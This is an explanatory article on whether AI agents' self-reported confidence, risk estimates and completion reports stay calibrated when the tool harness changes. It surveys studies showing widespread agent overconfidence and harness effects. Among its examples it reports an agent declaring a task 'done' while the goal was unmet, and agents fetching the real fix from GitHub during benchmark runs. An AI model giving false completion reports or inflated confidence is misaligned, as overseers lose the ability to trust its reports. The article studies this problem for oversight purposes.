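# Do AI agents' self-reported confidence and risk estimates stay calibrated when the tool harness changes?

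## What are a harness, a confidence report and calibration?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. An easy way to judge how far to trust an agent is to ask it how likely it is to succeed, how likely a command is to do damage, or whether the job is finished. The answers help only if they match what happens. Whether they match may depend on the model and also on the software around it, which differs between products and changes often.

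### The model and the software around it

A coding agent that repairs bugs might have a shell for running commands, a file editor and a test runner. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a typical repair in which the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model only produces text, some of which requests tool calls. Other software carries out each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results is called a trajectory.

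That other software is the harness. An agent is a model plus a harness, in the formula of *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, and the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic uses the word in the same way in its glossary, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude the model inside it. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets a stricter test: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. Read to the letter, this would arguably exclude some software that researchers routinely call a harness, so the broad sense is more practical. (Two neighbouring terms cause confusion. An "evaluation harness" is the software that runs benchmark tasks and grades the results. "Scaffold" is often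 a synonym for harness, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the layer that shapes behaviour: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the parsing of responses and the memory across steps.)

A developer can change nearly all of this without changing the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models through three harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single shell tool and never trims the history, so an attempt stops when the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and send long system prompts. They also compact the history as it grows, replacing the older parts with a summary. In a long bug repair, the model might therefore still have the full text of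 the first error message in one harness, but only a summary of it in another.

Permissions are another part of the harness that can change. Claude Code can ask the user before every edit and shell command, have a separate classifier model review the actions, or restrict the model to proposing a plan. Permissions also cover network access, which can affect results a lot. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials, and they discarded those runs. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also counts as part of the harness how observations return to the model, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop. Users can easily miss some of what the harness adds, such as the reminders that Claude Code inserts into the conversation when, for instance, a file that the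 model read earlier changes on disk.

According to a count cited by Liu and Han, popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, mostly with changes to prompts, tools and context management.

### What an agent can report about itself

Stated confidence is a probability of success that the model gives in words or numbers; many papers call it verbalized confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write the quantity as

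$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

where $t$ is the task, $M$ the underlying model and $\mathcal{I}$ the information available when the question comes. They ask at several points. Before the run, the assessing agent sees the task description and the code repository, but cannot execute or modify anything. During the run, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it sees the trajectory so far. After the run it sees the proposed patch, already applied to the code. In the example that opens their paper, a bug in an authentication service, the estimates were 72% before, 78% midway and 92% afterwards. The patch failed.

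"Self-reported" confidence does not always come from the agent that did the work. Kaddour and colleagues ask a separate agent, which has the same underlying model but may have a different prompt and different information from the agent that does the repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts the agent that did the work to rate its own confidence on completion. Both numbers are called stated confidence, although the two assessors have not seen the same things.

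A risk estimate is the model's stated probability that an action, or a whole run, will cause harm or break a rule. Harm is different from failure. The coding agent may fix the bug but delete a directory that somebody needed, or it may fail and leave everything intact, so a high probability of success doesn't imply a low probability of harm. One can ask for a risk estimate before the run, before each tool call, or after the run. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit with a built-in analyzer that labels the risk of each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown. A second component can hold risky calls until the user approves them. These labels are not probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration until somebody defines what frequency of harm labels such as "medium" stand for.

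Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, so a 1% chance of wiping a production database can outweigh a 30% chance of a stray formatting change. It also matters how concrete the question is. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates three tests: whether a model can say that an action described in the abstract is dangerous, whether it can spot the risk in a specific trajectory, and whether it avoids the risk when it has to act. Passing the first test is weak evidence that a model will pass the other two.

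The last type is the completion report, a statement or signal from the agent that the task, or a stage of it, is done. It carries no probability and can't be made before the run. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) point out in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* that many agent frameworks use such signals in deciding whether to continue or stop. In their example from a simulated telecom help desk, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The model called a function named "done" when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the software stopped with the goal unmet. A completion report can therefore end a run, while a probability requested after the run has no effect on it. Anthropic's glossary recommends giving the agent a check that it can run, such as a test suite, because otherwise only the agent determines when the work is finished.

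### Calibration and its measures

The failed patch at 92% does not show that the estimate was bad. If 92% is right, about one run in twelve with that estimate should fail. Only a collection of runs can show whether stated probabilities are any good, and calibration is the name for the match. Write $Y = 1$ for a success, $Y = 0$ for a failure and $c$ for the stated confidence. The agent is calibrated if

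$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it uses: of the runs given 70%, 70% succeed. A risk estimate fits the same formula with harm in place of success. A bare completion report does not, and one can only count how often it is wrong.

The formula requires a correct record of $Y$, which is not always available. An agent that solves a task with high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues analyzed only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The agents' calibration looked markedly better on the 26 clean tasks.

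Multiplying the probabilities of success for each step also does not reliably give the probability that the whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent takes two steps and the success of both depends on the same toss of a fair coin. A confidence of 50% at each step is calibrated and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds exactly when the first fails, the product is still 25% but the run never succeeds. For estimates made during a run, Lin and colleagues also require calibration at each checkpoint separately, because when estimates are pooled, underconfidence early in the run can cancel out overconfidence later.

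Four measures recur in the literature. For $N$ runs with confidences $c_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the calibration gap is mean confidence minus success rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A positive gap is overconfidence, the direction in which agents usually err. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the runs into bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and success rate $\bar{y}_b$ in each bin, and weights it by the number of runs $n_b$ there:

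$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both, though Rabanser and colleagues report one minus each, so that higher is better. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the agent states $c$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$, which is smallest when $c = q$, so the score rewards honesty. The fourth measure, AUROC, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

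Suppose the coding agent attempts ten bugs and states its confidence before each one. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Mean confidence is 0.70 and five of the ten runs succeed, so the gap is +0.20. With one bin for each stated value, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28. The ECE is larger than the gap because the agent was underconfident in the 30% bin. That underconfidence cancels some of the overconfidence in the gap but adds to the ECE. The squared differences sum to 0.61 over the five successes and 2.37 over the five failures, so the Brier score is 2.98 / 10 = 0.298.

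For AUROC, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.66. Ties matter when an agent favours round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strict wins, so it would give 0.52 on these ten runs.

### Why no single measure is enough

Two other agents attempt the same ten bugs as this agent, with the same outcomes. One always reports 50% confidence. The other reports 95% on the five runs that succeed and 90% on the five that fail.

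| Agent | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.298 | 0.66 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 95% on successes, 90% on failures | +0.425 | 0.475 | 0.406 | 1.00 |

The constant answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a person decide which of the ten patches to review. Lin and colleagues point out that any predictor that always states the overall success rate is calibrated but gives no information about individual cases. The agent in the last row ranks the patches perfectly, so a threshold between 90% and 95% would accept every good patch and reject every bad one. But someone has to know where to set that threshold. A user who takes "90%" to mean a 90% chance of success would accept all five of the patches that don't work.

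A decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy explains why the constant answer also has the best Brier score of the three. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the success rate. For the first agent this is 0.098 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.298. Separating easy cases from hard ones lowers its score by 0.050, but miscalibration raises it by about twice as much. The first two terms are zero for the constant answer, so its score is 0.250.

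The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Putting the last agent's 90% and 95% answers into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.475 to 0.425, even though the agent hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can reverse the ranking of two methods. Small samples also distort the ECE. Two runs at 30% confidence can only have a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a calibrated agent will appear miscalibrated.

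### Calibration in one harness and in another

The usual notation hides a dependence. The expression for $P(\mathrm{IS})$ contains a symbol for the model, one for the task and one for the available information, but none for the harness. Yet the probability in the definition of calibration is a frequency over actual runs, and every run takes place in some harness. It would be more exact to write

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M,H,T}(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

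for a model $M$ in a harness $H$ on a set of tasks $T$. Suppose that this holds. Now replace $H$ with another harness and keep the model and the tasks. Does it still hold?

An agent's calibration can change with the harness even if its answers don't. If a new harness raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, an agent that still answers 50% is now underconfident by 20 points. A model that took the new tools into account might adjust its estimate by the right amount, or by too much. We can't tell which from the definition of calibration, and seldom from published calibration figures. Kaddour and colleagues ran all their assessing agents in mini-SWE-agent. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and list this as a limitation because another harness could give qualitatively different results.

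Outcomes vary even when nobody changes anything, so an experiment also needs a baseline. Liu and Han repeat runs with the same model, harness and tasks, and call these repetitions reruns. On their 45 hardest coding tasks, a rerun reversed a median of 13% of outcomes. A shift in calibration after a harness change is evidence about the harness only if it is larger than the shift a rerun produces.

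## How well do agents judge themselves when the harness stays the same?

To tell whether a new harness has made an agent's estimates worse, we need to know how good they were in the old one. The evidence so far suggests they were poor. Four studies measured stated confidence without setting out to change the harness. Nearly every model in them overestimated how often it would succeed, and stated confidence only weakly predicted which runs would succeed. The studies differ on how confidence changes during a run, probably in part because the estimates came from different sources with access to different information.

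### A separate assessor with the same model

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the repairs. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each run.

| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before (95% interval) | AUROC after (95% interval) |
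|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 (not given) | 0.51 (not given) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

Estimates made after the run were too high by an average of 38 percentage points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Their Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. The models were also usually wrong when they agreed. Before the run, all three gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

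Judging by AUROC, assessors seem to do slightly worse after seeing the patch, even though a finished patch should be informative. But all four intervals in the table extend to 0.50 or below, so the assessors may have been guessing. Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because it appears in all three models, and propose that a plausible patch anchors the assessor. In one task, which concerned dark-mode settings in the browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success before the run was 45%, because the agent would need to know an exact Chromium setting without an outside reference. After the run, the assessor found the code's logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. A prompt that told the assessor to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models but didn't remove it.

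Confidence fell during the run. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, the mean estimate was 67%, 63% and 47% for GPT, 87%, 80% and 67% for Gemini, and 58%, 37% and 17% for Claude. Average confidence in successful runs and in failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the fall was not a useful sign that a run would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second.

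Claude's average estimate also rose from 17% three quarters of the way through the run to 61% after it, although the outcomes were the same in both cases. The increase came from changes in the material and the prompt. During the run, the assessor saw an unfinished trajectory and was told to look for signs of confusion. Afterward, it saw a finished patch and was given a different prompt.

The assessor and the worker also used different harnesses. Kaddour and colleagues gave the assessor only read access so that it couldn't see test results. They don't name the worker's harness, but a worker that produces patches must at least be able to edit files. The assessor's estimates were therefore made in one harness and forecast runs in another.

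Models' bias toward their own work can't be the main explanation for their overconfidence, because on a subset of 25 tasks, every combination of judge and patches was overconfident. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The higher ratings for GPT's patches may be partly justified, because GPT solved more tasks.

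### Asking the agent that does the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) removed the mismatch by asking the working agent itself. They gave 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified to five OpenAI configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning) and five Claude configurations, the newest of them Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had bash and Python and a budget of 70 tool calls. After every call, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked for the probability that it would resolve the issue. They asked a last question after submission. In the system prompt, they told the model that the quality of its estimates mattered, not its success at the repairs.

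For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agent got to know the task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All ten configurations were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than at the first step in only four configurations, all from OpenAI. In the Sonnet models, it rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved but also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, until it was similar for both. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

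Confidence rose during the run in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and they also differed in who gave the estimate. An assessor reading another agent's unfinished work, with a prompt that mentions confusion, has reasons for doubt that a working agent might not consider. Neither study directly tests whether this explains the difference. In both studies, confidence moved in much the same direction whether or not the run was on track to succeed. For anyone who wants to use confidence as a warning, that is a more serious problem than the difference between the studies.

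A simpler experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that overconfidence doesn't come from long tasks. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, each of which needed only a single answer. The models estimated their probability of solving each problem before attempting it in a separate prompt. They had no tools and hardly any harness, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before making its prediction. Every model was still overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. As general capability rose, overconfidence shrank and ranking appeared to improve within the Claude family, but not within the Llama or GPT families.

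In the remaining experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts in a row. It could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar for a correct solution and losing a dollar for a wrong one. Earlier contracts and results stayed in its context, so it could learn from failure. The researchers built 512 sequences from 271 problems that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could, so that half of the contracts were solvable and accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After eight contracts, every model's mean estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Its AUROC did not improve, so its profits rose only because it took fewer contracts.

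In nearly all cases, the models accepted a contract if their stated confidence was above some threshold, so their stated confidence was tied to their decisions. Barkan and colleagues interpret the high thresholds as risk aversion. But a model with no aversion to risk would behave the same way if it treated its own stated 80% as about a 50% chance of success, and the contract data are consistent with both explanations. Either way, Sonnet 3.5 chose better than its stated confidence alone would suggest, and a user who saw only those numbers would have missed most of the improvement.

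### Confidence as a ranking

Poorly calibrated confidence may still rank runs correctly, which is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which patches to review first. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on simulated shopping, household and website tasks. The agents stated their confidence at every step under three different prompts, with 100 tasks for each combination of prompt and benchmark. GPT-5.1's success rate was below its stated confidence in every test, and the ECE of its last estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Its confidence was much better at ranking runs. When Matsnev combined the step confidences multiplicatively into one score per run, GPT-5.1's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.88 on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 0.90 to 0.96 on the household benchmark ALFWorld.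 These results suggest that stated confidence is usable for ranking but not as a probability.

The conclusion is only partly right, because much of the ranking comes from run length. Matsnev checked this by replacing every stated confidence with a random number while keeping the number of steps. On ALFWorld, the random numbers scored 0.92 to 0.94. A score of one divided by the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99, better than the real confidences under every prompt. Long runs on ALFWorld tend to fail, and run length can be measured without asking the agent. On WebShop, the real confidences beat run length by only 0.02 to 0.05. On the website benchmark REAL, they scored between 0.46 and 0.66, so there was little ranking to explain.

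A single confidence number also mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent told to "find a shirt" may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of shirts or because nobody told it the colour. Matsnev therefore had agents give a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how underspecified the request was, and ask the user for details if the score was 0.5 or higher. On versions of the benchmarks in which half of the requests lacked details, this improved the detection of incomplete requests in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. Models used the scale differently, however. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's share rose from 93% to 98%. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore miss nearly all incomplete requests when used with another.

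Asking an agent for its confidence may affect how well it does the task. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the success rate was 28.6% with a simple confidence prompt, 27.8% when past confidence reports stayed in the history, and 27.0% when the agent also had to judge the request. Matsnev calls this capability dilution. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it complicates measurement, because the confidence question is part of the harness.

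### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Multiplying an agent's step confidences can give the wrong probability for the whole run even if the confidence for every step is calibrated. The coin example from Lin and colleagues was an extreme case. For a more ordinary one, suppose a coding agent must find a bug and then fix it. Over 100 runs, each step succeeds 80 times, and the agent states 80% confidence for each. Both estimates are calibrated, and their product is 64%. If both steps fail in the same 20 runs, perhaps because those bugs are obscure, 80 runs succeed. If each step fails in a different 20 runs, only 60 succeed.

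The gap between the product and the truth depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. If the steps have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of each outcome, then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

In the example both standard deviations are 0.4, so this is $0.64 + 0.16\rho$, which gives 80% for $\rho = 1$ and 60% for $\rho = -0.25$. The step confidences carry no information about $\rho$. The uncertainty grows over long runs. With twenty steps at 97% each, the product is 54%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

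The probability that every step in a run succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. An agent's confidence in a step can be right on average over all runs and still differ from that conditional probability. Using the product as the run's chance of success also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which is false for an agent that can notice a broken edit and undo it.

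Multiplying step success rates gave too pessimistic an estimate of error-free runs when Lin and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld. The environment's built-in planner shows how many moves remain, so a step can be counted as correct if it doesn't make the remaining plan longer. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, the product of the actual step success rates over 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs had no incorrect step up to that point. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low because successes cluster in the same runs.

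When stated confidences are multiplied instead of the actual rates, the error can easily go the other way. In a separate test, an agent answered chains of four independent maths or trivia questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over the chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the discrepancy, and the effect of the correlation was about a tenth as large. Dependence between steps can make the product of calibrated estimates wrong, but agents' stated confidences are usually so inaccurate that they cause most of the error.

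### Confidence over the course of a run

The alternative is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed, and to compare the answers with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Each checkpoint supplies a pair: the stated probability that the run will succeed, and a 1 or 0 for whether it eventually did. One sorts the pairs from all runs into bins by stated probability and computes

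$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{r}_b \rvert$$

where $n$ is the total number of checkpoints, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\bar{r}_b$ their mean stated probability and $\bar{y}_b$ the share that belong to successful runs. This is the ordinary ECE with checkpoints in place of runs. Long runs therefore count for more, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent, because they share an outcome.

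Pooling all checkpoints can also hide errors. Suppose an agent always states a 50% chance of success, and 60 of its 100 runs succeed. Fifty runs reach a late checkpoint, and 15 of those succeed. The agent's estimate is 10 points too low at the first checkpoint and 20 points too high at the late one. But 75 of the 150 pooled checkpoints belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap at each stage, with its sign.

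They did so for four combinations of model and task. Two used HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, with a limit of six steps. The other two used ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. For comparison, they fitted a simple model whose only input was the number of steps taken so far.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | Ranking by stated confidence, compared with step number |
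|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | No clear difference (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | Better |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | Worse (0.53 against 0.76) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | Worse (0.29 against 0.77) |

In every row, the agent is more overconfident late in the run than early, but the pooled figure doesn't show this change. For Qwen2.5-32B, the TC-ECE was 0.125, which looks moderate, but the gap rose steadily from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth. A correction fitted on all checkpoints together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. The late gap for Gemini is based on only 13 checkpoints, so its exact size is unreliable.

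Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number. It was clearly worse on ALFWorld, where the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, and a calibrated agent would lower its estimate for that reason alone. Llama's average estimate over the last ten steps was instead at least 83%. Its AUROC of 0.29 is worse than guessing, probably in part because long failed runs contribute so many late, confident answers. On the short HotpotQA runs, the step number had almost no predictive value for Gemini, and stated confidence ranked the checkpoints better.

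The step number gave better-calibrated probabilities than the agent's own answers. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, its calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.02, against 0.21 for the agent. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers fitted the step-number baseline to outcomes from the same task but used the agent's answers unadjusted. The ranking results are harder to dismiss. They also show that the baseline depends on the harness, since the step number is informative only relative to the step limit, which the harness sets.

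The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action, and these estimates erred in the opposite direction. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its actions was too low by 23 points early in the run and 31 points late, while its confidence in the whole run was far too high by the end. A run that has used up its budget fails even if its individual actions are good. On average, the first incorrect step came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both stated about 85% confidence in that action. The agent got back to where it had been before the error in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten of all runs with an error succeeded.

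Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Lin and colleagues ran on 28 August 2026, is the newest frontier model in these four studies, none of which includes a model released since mid-2026. It solved more HotpotQA questions than Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was about twice as high, at 0.248 against 0.125. Barkan and colleagues found that calibration improved with capability in the Claude family but not in the GPT or Llama families, so one can't assume that newer models are better calibrated.

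## How can a change of harness break calibration?

The calibration gap is mean stated confidence minus the success rate. A new harness can therefore change the gap only by changing how confident the agent is or how often it succeeds. Call the old harness $A$ and the new one $B$, and write $\bar{c}$ for mean confidence and $\bar{y}$ for the success rate on the same tasks. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

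$$\text{gap}_B - \text{gap}_A = (\bar{c}_B - \bar{c}_A) - (\bar{y}_B - \bar{y}_A)$$

The change in the gap equals the change in mean confidence minus the change in the success rate. This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any set of tasks.

Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them (the numbers are invented). Three things might happen when its harness changes.

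| Case | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| Success falls, confidence stays | 70% | 56% | +14 points | 0.266 |
| Confidence rises, success stays | 84% | 70% | +14 points | 0.230 |
| Both fall together | 56% | 56% | 0 | 0.246 |

A change of harness can break calibration by lowering an agent's success rate without lowering its confidence to match. This might happen if the new harness has no test runner and the agent doesn't account for that. The change can also raise confidence without improving the work, for example if a new system prompt calls the model an expert engineer. If the agent notices the missing test runner and lowers its estimates by the right amount, it stays calibrated even though it succeeds less often. The Brier score gets worse in all three cases. In the third, this is because outcomes are harder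 to predict when the success rate is near 50%, so a worse Brier score doesn't by itself show that calibration has broken.

A gap of zero also doesn't prove that the agent is still calibrated. Suppose that in the old harness the agent had answered 90% on 50 easy tasks and 50% on 50 hard ones, and had succeeded at those rates. In the new harness it lowers every estimate by 14 points, and its overall success rate also falls by 14 points, but all of the lost successes are on hard tasks. The agent now says 76% on the easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 36% on the hard ones, where it succeeds 22% of the time. The gap is still zero, but the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.14.

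Real agents seldom start out calibrated. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex had a 35% success rate, which it overestimated by 38 points. If a better harness raised that rate to 45% and the agent's estimates stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 28 points. The agent would look better calibrated even though it had not become better at judging itself.

### Why confidence and success can separate

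*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. $C$ builds the context, which is the text that the model reads. $U$ carries out the model's action and records the result. $T$ determines when to stop. In slightly changed notation, each step of a run is

$$k_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid k_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

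where $s_t$ is the current state (the history, the files, the remaining budget and so on), $k_t$ the context, $\pi$ the model's distribution over responses, $a_t$ its action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back.

A stated confidence is also a response sampled from $\pi$, so the harness can affect it only through the context, but success depends on all three procedures. If $U$ or $T$ imposes a limit that isn't stated in the context, the success rate can fall while an estimate made before the run stays the same. During the run, the agent can learn about the limit only from its effects.

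### What the agent can achieve

A limit on response length had this kind of effect in Liu and Han's experiments. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 447 software repairs from outside their hardest set. OpenCode capped each response at about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). If the model was still reasoning at that point, OpenCode cut it off and didn't prompt it to continue. This ended 34 attempts. Of these, 33 failed, and in 32 of them the model had not changed any files. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it almost always told the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there.

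An agent asked for its confidence before such a run can't allow for the cap unless it knows the cap exists. It also can't correct itself at the end, because the run stops in the middle of its reasoning. The cap may not be the only cause of OpenCode's lower success rate. With a larger cap, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. When Liu and Han instead gave OpenCode the instruction to continue that Claude Code uses, the pass rate on 41 tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, but chance could explain either improvement.

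Tools can have a similar effect. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points out of 100 in the OpenCode harness but 25.9 in Goose. In 261 Goose runs, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, nearly all to read a file. Other models read the files through the shell instead. The bad calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole difference. In some runs, the model eventually found the information it needed but never carried out its plan.

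Permissions can raise the success rate as well as lower it. In the runs with web access that Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of the attempts in which they fetched the real fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, but an agent that can look up the answer should be more confident than one that can't.

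A harness can also change how an agent fails without changing how often. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Lin and colleagues cited earlier) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must check the facts before it acts. On tasks that required a single action, GLM-5.2 succeeded about 32% of the time in ZCode, its developer's own harness, and 31% in a shared harness called Inspect. But in ZCode it acted before it had the required evidence in 66% of runs and failed to act in only 1%, while in Inspect it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. A stated 32% chance of success would therefore have been about right in both harnesses, but any single estimate of the risk of acting too early would have been badly wrong in at least one.

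### What the agent sees before it answers

When an agent is asked for an estimate, its context can differ between harnesses even if it performs equally well in both. Yao and colleagues found that the Nanobot harness sometimes removed evidence before the model had read it. In 38 of 237 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model received a notice about compaction instead of a tool result. In one repair, compaction kept much of the model's earlier reasoning but removed recent results, and the model repeatedly went back to read small pieces of the source code. An agent asked to judge its progress at that point would see its earlier reasoning but not the evidence for it. That might well inflate its confidence, but Yao and colleagues did not ask for estimates.

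Models also reread more of their own writing in some harnesses than in others. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest repairs, Liu and Han estimate that an average attempt added 58,000 tokens of the model's own text and reasoning to the history in Claude Code, 22,000 in OpenCode and under 2,000 in mini-SWE-agent. The Claude Code figure is partly inferred, because they could not directly observe whether Claude Code sends old reasoning back to the model.

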